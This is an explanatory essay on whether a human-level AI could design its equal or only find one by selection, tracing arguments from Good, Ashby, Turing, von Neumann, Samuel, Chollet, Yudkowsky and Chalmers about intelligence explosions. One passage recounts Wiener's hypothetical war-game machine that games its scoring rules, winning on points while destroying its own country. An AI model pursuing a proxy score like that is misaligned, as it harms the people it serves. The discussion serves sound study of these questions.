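# Can human-level intelligence design human-level AI, or only select for it?

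## What is the dispute about?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do the range of intellectual work a capable person can. Building AI is part of that work, so a system at that level might be able to build another at least as intelligent as itself. Researchers have argued about this since the late 1950s, and many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that such a system could. Some critics answer that no mind understands itself well enough to make its equal. Others object to the word "design". They say engineers made today's AI by trying many variants and keeping the ones that scored well, much as a breeder does, rather than by deducing it from a theory of intelligence.

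### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many writers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do the same.

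Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that people designed the machine and knew why it would work. If they did, then a machine that can design better things than people can could design a machine better than itself. But people might instead have found the machine by trying thousands of networks until one performed well. In that case, human design skill may fall far short of what is needed to produce such a machine, and a designer somewhat more skilled than people may fall short too.

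Good used the word "design" loosely. He thought that people would first have to understand more about the brain or about thought. But he also expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does, and its builders to find the right settings by "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment". In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had allowed that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. He also favoured some random wiring, partly because it might solve certain design problems "by simply evading them". He gave artificial selection as one reason for optimism, because people can control it intelligently, whereas natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind".

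### The weaker step

A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything is a lot to assume, and forecasters often start with less. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The designer in this version is roughly as able as one exceptional person. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. If it did, he said, the main hope would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way past it.

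The 1965 paper also describes another route from human-level to ultraintelligent machines. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, Good thought it fairly probable that the same machine "at double the cost" could be ultraintelligent, though he gave no calculation for the factor of two. This route doesn't require the machine to be good at design, because its builders pay for more of the same machine.

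Recent forecasters also begin near human level. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), imagined hundreds of millions of human-level systems doing AI research and compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, start from the point at which AI systems can "design and build" more capable ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Good's definition does not help with the early part of such a path, where the forecaster has to suppose that systems no more able than their makers can match or improve on their makers' achievements.

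Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, are racing to automate AI research, as Booth (2026) reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*. Salvaggio (2026), a sceptic, asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, from a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to METR, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and AI help with code accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns how much AI speeds up an organisation of people, and a company could get that speed-up from systems that couldn't build their equals alone.

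### One person or thousands

"Human-level" can mean the level of one person or of an organised group. Good's definition compares the machine with any single man. But thousands of people made today's AI systems, using computers, libraries and inherited know-how. The fact that a large company can build an AI system is therefore poor evidence that a system at the level of one employee could do the same.

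The difference may matter less for machines, because their owners can copy them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, estimates that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations number perhaps in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with an AI system at that level could run thousands or millions of copies. Good had already noted that machines able to exchange information quickly would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on slow speech. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. But a million copies of one researcher may share that researcher's blind spots, so they may not have the range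 of skills found in a large human organisation.

### Design and selection

In this dispute, design means making something from an understanding of why it will work, so that the maker can predict its success before testing it. Selection means producing variants, testing them and keeping the better ones, without needing to know why they are better. In natural selection, survival and reproduction determine which variants remain, and nobody sets a goal. In artificial selection, someone chooses which trait to select for, as when a farmer breeds the cows that give the most milk.

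In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the investor Steve Jurvetson contrasted designed systems with evolved ones. Engineers can predict and control what they design, and can reuse its parts, but designed systems break easily and had, in his view, "conquered only simple problems so far". Evolved systems can be robust and very complex, but their makers may have no idea how they work inside. For example, the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved a program that sorted numbers well but had inscrutable code.

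A lock shows how differently design and selection can perform. It has 20 switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings opens it. A locksmith using design works out the right setting from an understanding of the mechanism and sets it at once.

Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can also open the lock if she has a gauge that shows, after each test, how many switches are right. She tests any setting to get a starting count, then flips one switch and tests again. If the count goes up, she leaves the switch where it is, and if it goes down, she puts it back. She does the same with each remaining switch. This takes at most 21 tests, one to start and one for each of the 20 switches. She has then opened the lock by selection, but she still can't explain how it works.

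Without the gauge, a test shows only "open" or "shut", and a failure rules out just one setting. If she never repeats a setting, the right one is equally likely to come at any point, so she needs on average (1,048,576 + 1) ÷ 2 tests, or about 524,000. At one test a minute, that would take about a year without a break, compared with 21 minutes with the gauge. A twenty-first switch would add one test with the gauge and double the work without it. Selection depends on partial credit, which means a variant that is closer to right has to score better than one that is further off.

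The economist Herbert Simon used a similar example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A safe has ten dials with a hundred positions each, and a burglar who tries settings blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct position, about 500 attempts are enough. Simon added that partial results must also survive. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. The first loses everything he has assembled whenever the telephone rings. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then combines these in tens, so he loses only a little work. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a call each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon did not treat this number as a serious estimate for biology, but he thought that complex organisms evolve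 much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

Simon also thought that people solve problems in much the same way. Someone looking for a proof tries one step after another and follows up those that seem to bring the goal nearer. He described human problem solving as "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". If so, the locksmith and the woman with the gauge differ less than they seem to, because the locksmith's knowledge may itself have come from earlier trials. Designing then differs from selecting only in degree, according to how much the maker can predict before the test. Simon's evidence came from tasks such as proofs, puzzles and chess, and nobody had then tried the method on anything like a mind.

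Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape. Each possible variant is a point on a map, neighbouring points differ by one small change, and height is the score. With the gauge, the lock's landscape is a single hill, because at least one flip leads upward from any wrong setting. Without the gauge, the landscape is flat except for a spike at the correct setting.

In a third kind of landscape, a search that makes one small change at a time can get stuck. Suppose the gauge is faulty and scores two of the switches as a pair, giving two points when both are right, one when both are wrong and none when only one is right. Someone who starts with both wrong will correct the other 18 and score 19. Flipping either of the last two switches now lowers the score to 18, so she flips it back, and the lock stays shut. She is at a local optimum, a variant that no single small change improves although a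 better one exists elsewhere. She could escape by flipping switches two at a time, trying up to 190 pairs, or by finding out what is wrong with the gauge.

Engineers train neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, by gradient descent. A computer works out how each of the network's adjustable numbers affects its error, then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the lock analogy, this is like having a gauge that simultaneously shows which way to move each switch. Jurvetson's essay groups this kind of training with evolution, but other writers dispute that classification.

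### Three claims

People who argue about whether AI can build AI often run together three claims:

- A mind can design its equal, from an understanding of why the new mind will work.
- A mind can obtain its equal by selection, whether or not it understands the result.
- Selection can go all the way to the level a forecaster has in mind, without getting stuck.

If a mind can design its equal, thought is the main limit on progress. Adding researchers, or running them faster, brings the next system sooner, and few experiments are needed because the designers know roughly what will work. Aschenbrenner's hundreds of millions of artificial researchers would then speed up progress nearly in proportion to their number. Progress could be abrupt, and outsiders might see little sign of it in advance. Even if the claim is false, the forecast of human-level AI could still be right. On the ordinary scientific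 account, natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer. This is a reason to think selection can reach the human level, though Good conceded that it took a long time and a wide area.

If a mind can produce its equal only by selection, the pace of progress depends on how many tests it can run, how much computing power and time each one takes, and how much credit the scores give for partial success. A million copies of an AI researcher could propose new variants very quickly, but they would then have to wait for the same computers to train and test them. The copies might help by choosing better experiments. A forecaster would still have to consider computing power and time as well as the number of minds, and could say much less about what the resulting system would be like than if it had been designed.

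The last claim is about how far the process goes. With the faulty gauge, the score climbs steadily to 19 out of 20 and then stops without warning. If AI development is like that, a forecaster who extends a rising line of test scores will be right until the scores stop rising. If it is not, developers with enough tests can build systems far more capable than themselves without understanding more than they do now.

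Yudkowsky sketched opposed positions that depend largely on this point, though he framed them in terms of the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. He compared that return to the number of new neutrons that each neutron releases in a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if that number is below one, and he called the corresponding case an intelligence "fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy gains soon run out, so each further improvement takes many times more effort than the last. The argument for an "explosion" is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called that comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He placed "combustion" between the two, with a return slightly above one. In that case, AI gradually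 speeds up economic growth, and the world economy contributes more to progress than any single system does.

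## Can a maker produce something that outdoes it?

Philosophers long held that a cause cannot contain less than its effect. René Descartes used this principle in his *Meditations* (1641) to argue that a finite mind could not have invented its own idea of an infinite God. The argument from design, which infers a divine designer from the intricacy of living things, rests on a similar assumption. Roger Conant, introducing *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of papers by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, describes this assumption as the supposedly self-evident truth that no machine can show more design than its designer put in. If that is right, neither people nor human-level AIs can build a machine more capable than themselves.

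In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann put the same intuition in engineering terms. If one automaton can build another, it seems that the builder must contain a complete description of the product and the machinery to read and follow it. The builder should then be more complex than the product, and complexity should fall with each generation. Von Neumann found this plausible but plainly at odds with nature, since organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has even increased over long periods of evolution.

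### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This could mean that the programmer must know the answers, or only a procedure for finding them. Someone can order a machine to try every setting of a lock without knowing which one will open it. Lovelace's remark rules out a machine that outdoes its programmer only if it means that the programmer must know the answers.

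Alan Turing (1950), a founder of computer science, replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had seen no evidence of machines that could learn, but that this did not show nobody could build one. Turing said machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best moves in every position, but a beginner who has just learnt the rules still plays badly.

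### Ashby's chess machine

Ashby, a British psychiatrist, asked in a 1952 paper whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He meant winning through better judgement, rather than only by calculating further ahead.

Suppose the designer is a mediocre chess player who writes his best advice into the machine as rules. The rules will prevent many blunders, but they will also exclude moves that are beyond him, such as a deep sacrifice that he mistakes for a blunder. Adding more of his rules only makes the machine play more like him. Better moves therefore have to come from a source that his judgement has not filtered, and Ashby proposed a random one. The machine would try out random ways of playing and keep the ones that won, so the designer would only have to recognise checkmate and not the brilliant moves that led to it.

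Ashby also put the argument to a meeting of cyberneticists in 1952, where the engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected to the random source. They said randomness adds no information, and a machine that tried the possibilities systematically would do just as well.

They were right about the noise, which contains nothing about chess. If only one of N ways of playing is good enough, a machine that draws at random and may repeat itself needs N tests on average, while one that works through a list in arbitrary order needs (N + 1) ÷ 2. Turing preferred random search for learning machines because it needs no record of what has failed, and because a systematic search may start in a huge region that contains no solutions. But his example favours the systematic method. He wanted a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and the only one is 81. A person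 counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. The gap narrows when there are many solutions, as Turing thought there would be for a learning machine.

Ashby's machine would play nonsense forever without feedback from its wins and losses, but it doesn't need randomness. With that feedback, it could still improve if he replaced the random source with a simple counter that stepped through every possible rule. Ashby comes close to conceding this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he calls a factor random if it is uncorrelated with the main system. He wrote that the digits of pi would do, although they are completely determined.

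But the feedback has to be informative. A machine that starts with random rules will lose every game against a competent opponent, so its results won't show which rules are slightly better. It needs opponents weak enough that a small improvement wins it some extra games.

### Intelligence as selection

In 1956 Ashby extended the chess argument to intelligence in general, suggesting in his book that "intellectual power" may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". A child who names an object in an intelligence test picks one word from those she knows, and most puzzles ask for one element from a set. Producing candidates is easy. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he imagined a child who doodles a correct equation of 13 symbols by chance. With 50 possible symbols in each place, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 10^22. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules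 in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. Neither the air nor the doodling child rejects the wrong strings. A child who learns some mathematics does reject them, and so becomes "not more but less productive".

Ashby said that a critic who thinks a machine can select only what its designer made it to select is like a medieval engineer who insists that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. A stoker can drive a whole factory because his small effort releases the energy in the coal, and Ashby thought that selection could work in two stages in the same way. Suppose a man who knows two plumbers decides to ring one of them, and his secretary looks up the number. His choice between two options is one bit of selection, while finding one number among 50,000 is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

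Ashby's book gives a more practical example. Someone who corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year makes 36,500 choices between heating and cooling. If he can build a thermostat by making only 1,000 such choices, he has amplified his power of selection about 36 times.

These figures count how many alternatives someone rules out, not how hard it is to know which ones to rule out. Nobody would call the secretary cleverer than her employer because she can use a directory. Ashby admitted that the designer of an amplifier is "robbing" some abundant source. The secretary relies on the people who compiled the directory, and the thermostat responds to the temperature of the water. Likewise, for a machine to have better judgement than its maker, something else must supply what the maker lacks. Ashby thought the environment does this for animals. In his account, genes build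 a brain that can learn, and experience then gives it abilities the genes could not have specified in detail.

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. When the needles were not stable at the centre, a device tried new settings for the boxes, from about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles settled there. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combination would succeed. He proposed that a much larger device of this kind could be connected to a country's economy, where it would keep changing things until, for example, fewer than 100,000 people were unemployed.

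Ashby proved that if such a system ever settles permanently, the desired condition holds, because the random source keeps disturbing the system for as long as the condition fails. But the theorem does not guarantee that the system will settle. If each independent trial has probability p of success, the average wait is 1/p trials, and a single trial on a real economy could take years. His remedies were to search in a fast model instead of the real system, to use past knowledge, and to choose parts one at a time where they do not affect each other. Choosing parts one at a time shortens the search as the clicking dials do on Simon's faulty safe. All three remedies work only if someone already knows something about the problem, such as which parts are independent.

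### Turing's child machine

Turing had reached a similar plan by estimating how long it would take to write a mind by hand. He guessed that a machine needed about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

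Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and changes to it as mutations. The experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection, so in the terms of this dispute he was proposing artificial selection.

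Turing hoped that an experimenter could improve a machine faster than evolution would, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge them sooner. The experimenter can also do better than random mutation, because if he can trace the cause of a weakness, "he can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". The second reason involves some design, since the experimenter understands part of the machine well enough to predict that a change will help. But he doesn't have to understand all of it, and Turing expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

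Turing also saw that if a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of signals the teacher gives. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel for giving the machine instructions in some language. The same limit applies to Ashby's chess player, which learns at most one bit from each game if it can only win or lose.

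Turing had little evidence that any of this would work. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also compared minds to nuclear piles, as Yudkowsky did much later. He thought most human minds produce, on average, less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce more than one and build whole theories. He asked whether a machine could do the same, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

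### Von Neumann's threshold

Turing's machine has a teacher who keeps adding to it. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build another as complex as itself from loose parts. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers, and described a machine with three components:

- A constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
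- A copier duplicates any description.
- A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the copied description into the new machine and releases it.

The machine is then given a description of these three components together. The constructor builds a second set of all three, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the copy. The result is a machine exactly like the original. The process is not circular, because the description covers only the three components. It does not have to describe itself, since the machine copies it as well as following it as instructions.

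The constructor can also build machines larger and more complex than itself if someone gives it a long enough description. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a minimum level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". He did not say where that level lies, and he acknowledged that nobody had clearly defined the "complication" he was talking about.

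He also showed how such machines could change over generations. If the description includes an extra device, the machine builds that device as well as reproducing itself. A random change to this part of the description alters the device but leaves the ability to reproduce intact, so the offspring inherit the change. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of Binghamton University lecture notes, von Neumann considered copying alone trivial, since crystals can do it. He wanted to find the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that he was interested only in machines capable of "inheritable mutations".

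This refutes the idea that a builder must be more complex than its product. But the constructor still needs a description as complex as whatever it builds, and von Neumann's scheme does not explain how anyone would find the description of a better machine. In nature, mutation and selection produced such descriptions. Engineers would first have to get complete plans for a human-level AI, but with those plans they could presumably build it, whatever mathematical theorems imply about minds that try to understand themselves.

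### Samuel and Wiener

Arthur Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer at IBM could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of playing time. Samuel had given it the rules, a preference for quick wins and slow losses, and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but not how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad.

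The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. It then chose the move that led to the best score if both sides played well. To learn the weights, one version of the program played against another. The first adjusted its weights after every move, while the second kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If the first version won, the second copied its weights. If the first did badly, it received an arbitrary change and tried again, which could free it from a local optimum. This is close to Ashby's scheme, and it avoids the problem of the unbeatable opponent, because a program that plays a version of itself always has an opponent near its own level.

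Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used Samuel's result as a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. In his view, machines already overcame "some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. He said that the checkers program beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played against it found its tactics original. He feared that people would understand what a fast machine was doing only after it was too late to intervene. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

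Samuel replied in *Science* later that year, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his answer. He wrote that a machine is "not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel's own program had learned to outplay him, and Wiener had used it to attack the belief that Samuel was defending.

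The two men were partly talking about different things. Samuel was right that he had chosen the goal. But Wiener's claim about originality was about skill, and Samuel had not put in the weights that made the program a better player than he was. One could say he put them in indirectly, since they followed from the rules, the learning procedure and the games. In that sense nothing comes out that has not been put in, but this doesn't limit how well the machine can play. Nor does it guarantee safety, since a programmer may not foresee what his instructions will lead to. Neither man seems to have persuaded the other. In later comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" and described an earlier paper, in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, as "level-headed".

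But the program had not outdone people in general. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". In the 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement but said the program still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work created a false impression that checkers was a "solved" game, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Samuel's own understanding also limited the program. It could find better weights for the features on his list, but it could not weigh a feature he had never thought of.

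### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind removed that constraint in the board game Go. Its earlier program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. It started from random play, with the rules but no human games or list of features that experts considered important.

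AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, the program searched ahead by running 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. This search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program also added random noise so that it would occasionally explore moves that the network rated poorly. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to predict the moves that ranked highest in the search and the eventual winner. A new version of the network replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games between them. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

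The old principle is therefore false as a general rule about ability. Samuel's program outdid one person, and AlphaGo Zero outdid every person who had worked on it. DeepMind's researchers understood how the learning procedure worked, but they could not have written down the knowledge of Go that it produced.

They did have a clear score. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who has won, even if they play badly, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting on the outside world. Scoring an AI system on the quality of its research is much harder. An idea's value may take years to emerge, and a judge who could not have had the idea may not recognise that it is good. Developers can select for a proxy, a measurable trait that stands in for the one they want, but they then face the problem of Wiener's war game, in which the machine wins on points at the expense of what mattered.

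None of these machines took over its maker's job. AlphaGo Zero could beat its designers at Go, but it could not design another Go program, and Samuel's program could not have written a checkers program. To build its equal, an AI system would have to match its makers' ability to build it.

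## If no single person can design a mind, could a human-level AI?

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argues in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that no AI system will design a mind alone, because it would have to match an entire civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he helped to found.

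### Chollet's argument

Billions of people have lived, and none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet reasoned that if one brain could do that in a lifetime, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred", and concluded that no single brain can. Civilisation might, because people have built up books, mathematics, computers and science over thousands of years, and Chollet thinks most of our problem-solving ability lies in these shared tools. But an AI that civilisation produced would be one more individual within it, and could develop an AI greater than itself "no more than any of us can". It would contribute as clever people do, and progress would continue much as before.

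Chollet also denied that a better brain alone makes a mind much more capable. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he noted that children who grow up in the wild cannot learn language later. He wrote that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional achievements. He therefore expected an AI with a superhuman brain and a human body to do about as well as a clever person today.

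### What billions of failures show

Laplace's rule of succession can turn such a record into a probability. If you know nothing in advance about how often a coin lands heads, then after M heads and N tails the rule gives a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) that the next toss lands heads. After four tails and no heads, that is one in six. If ten billion people have failed to build a mind and nobody has succeeded, the rule gives the next person a chance of about one in ten billion.

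But the rule assumes that each person had the same chance of success. Almost all of those people lived before electronic computers existed, and most never tried to build a mind. In 1900, the same calculation would have given the next person almost no chance of flying a powered aeroplane, but the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that Chollet's reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem.

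If we count only people who have worked on AI with modern computers, and assume there have been 100,000 of them, the rule gives a chance of about one in 100,000. That is still low, and it fits the fact that large teams build today's systems. Chollet is probably right that one person can't build a mind from scratch.

An AI system, though, could build on the published research and on any code and records from its own development that its owners showed it. A person in the same position would already have a working human-level AI and the instructions for making it, and would want to make a slightly better one. Nobody has been in that position yet, so none of Chollet's billions of trials tested it.

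### Yudkowsky and Barak reply

Yudkowsky mainly attacked the step from people to AI. He argued that human brains are all very alike because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a new ability needs ten parts, and half the population has each part, only about one person in a thousand (2^10) has all ten. Selection then barely favours the parts, so complex abilities are nearly universal in a species. Einstein therefore could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack, and the gap between him and an average person is a poor guide to how far other kinds of mind could go. People build rockets, which even the cleverest chimpanzees don't do, and AlphaGo Zero had recently taken just three days to learn to outplay every human Go master.

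This reply helps less with an AI that is only human-level, since its abilities fall within the human range by definition. But Yudkowsky also pointed to advantages such an AI could have without being smarter than a person. Developers could specialise it for programming, whereas natural selection did not specialise people for building AI. Developers could also copy what it had learned, so new copies would not have to learn from scratch as newborn children do.

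Human-level AIs could also work faster than we do. Chollet wrote that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky later imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster than ours, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI might then progress 50 times as fast. In a simple model where researchers alternate between thinking and waiting for computers, a 50-fold gain requires that waiting originally took up only about 2 per cent of their time. If it took up half, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish only twice as soon. Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to shorten the wait by choosing smaller experiments, but he had no data to support the figure of 50.

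He also pointed out that Chollet's conclusion requires that no single agent can get much further alone on any problem civilisation has worked hard on. The computer Deep Blue had already shown that this is false in general when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chollet would need a reason to treat building AI as an exception. One possible reason is that research lacks the quick, clear score of a chess game. That would make research slower for a single system to master, but not impossible.

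Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, took a position between the two on his blog. He agreed with Chollet that people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone. But he thought scientific progress was speeding up, because scientists use each advance to make the next. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build better computers, which physicists then use to run simulations. Barak also said that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it was larger and faster than ours. This argument answers Chollet without assuming that any one AI is a genius. But Barak expected faster progress to come from better tools rather than from simulated people.

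### Chollet since 2017

Chollet still holds the part of his argument about bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said it typically does not lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar forecast about current AI, predicting that models will become central to their own development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Neither argument rules out an AI building its equal, though bottlenecks affect how long that takes.

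Chollet's research now aims at an AI that improves through experience. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, his laboratory, NDEA, wants to build a system that works like a programmer. A neural network would suggest promising pieces from a library of code, and a search procedure would assemble them into a program for each problem. The system would add useful new pieces to the library. The network's suggestions would give the search some of the foresight of design. This is consistent with Chollet's 2017 essay, which accepted self-improvement and denied only that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

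In March 2026, in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that the AI models of the time knew more than people but were poor at recombining that knowledge to handle something new. A model without this weakness would still be a single mind, so the 2017 argument would still apply to it.

### Extendible methods

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) approached the question through the methods that people might use to make AI. He argued that people will create human-level AI, probably within centuries, and that AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades. That AI, he argued, will lead to systems as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

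The middle step depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He considered five ways of producing a human-level mind:

- Direct programming is likely to be extendible, because programmers have been able to improve almost every program ever written. Chalmers doubted, however, that anyone would reach human-level AI this way.
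- Machine learning is likely to be extendible, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer.
- Artificial evolution, in which a computer varies and selects a population of programs, is likely to be extendible for the same kind of reason. Researchers could improve the procedure and keep it running.
- Brain emulation, a close simulation of a particular brain, is not obviously extendible. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of someone's brain is no more intelligent than a less accurate one.
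- Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible either. As Chalmers put it, better sex would not make our babies geniuses, although genetic engineering might change that.

He thought brain emulation could still help indirectly. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, or experiment on them to learn how thinking works, and so find an extendible method.

Machine learning and artificial evolution don't require anyone to understand why the resulting system is intelligent, so Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on a mind being able to design its equal. The New Atlantis reported a talk in which he called simulated evolution the most plausible route. In his argument, the people who made the human-level AI improve their method and obtain a more intelligent system without the AI's help, and only then does an AI take over as designer. If he is right, AI would pass the human level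 even if Chollet is correct that a human-level AI can't build its equal alone.

The word "easily" is the weak point. Chalmers inferred from the history of computing that people soon improve on any computational product. But a method might produce a human-level system only after years of effort and then leave little room for improvement. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough, because he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods.

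That expectation rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system it started from. Chalmers admitted that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent is followed by gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. In that case no generation is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the starting system. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but still found the thesis plausible, because small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design.

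The argument works for narrower abilities as well as for intelligence. Let G be some ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G in any system that a given mind can create. A mind can make its equal in G if its G′ is at least as high as its G. If G′ is higher than G and rises at least in proportion to G, each generation can outdo the one before. This helps against Chollet's doubts about general intelligence, because a programming system could start the process by writing better programming systems, without anyone having to measure its intelligence as a whole. Chalmers left open whether its other abilities would improve too.

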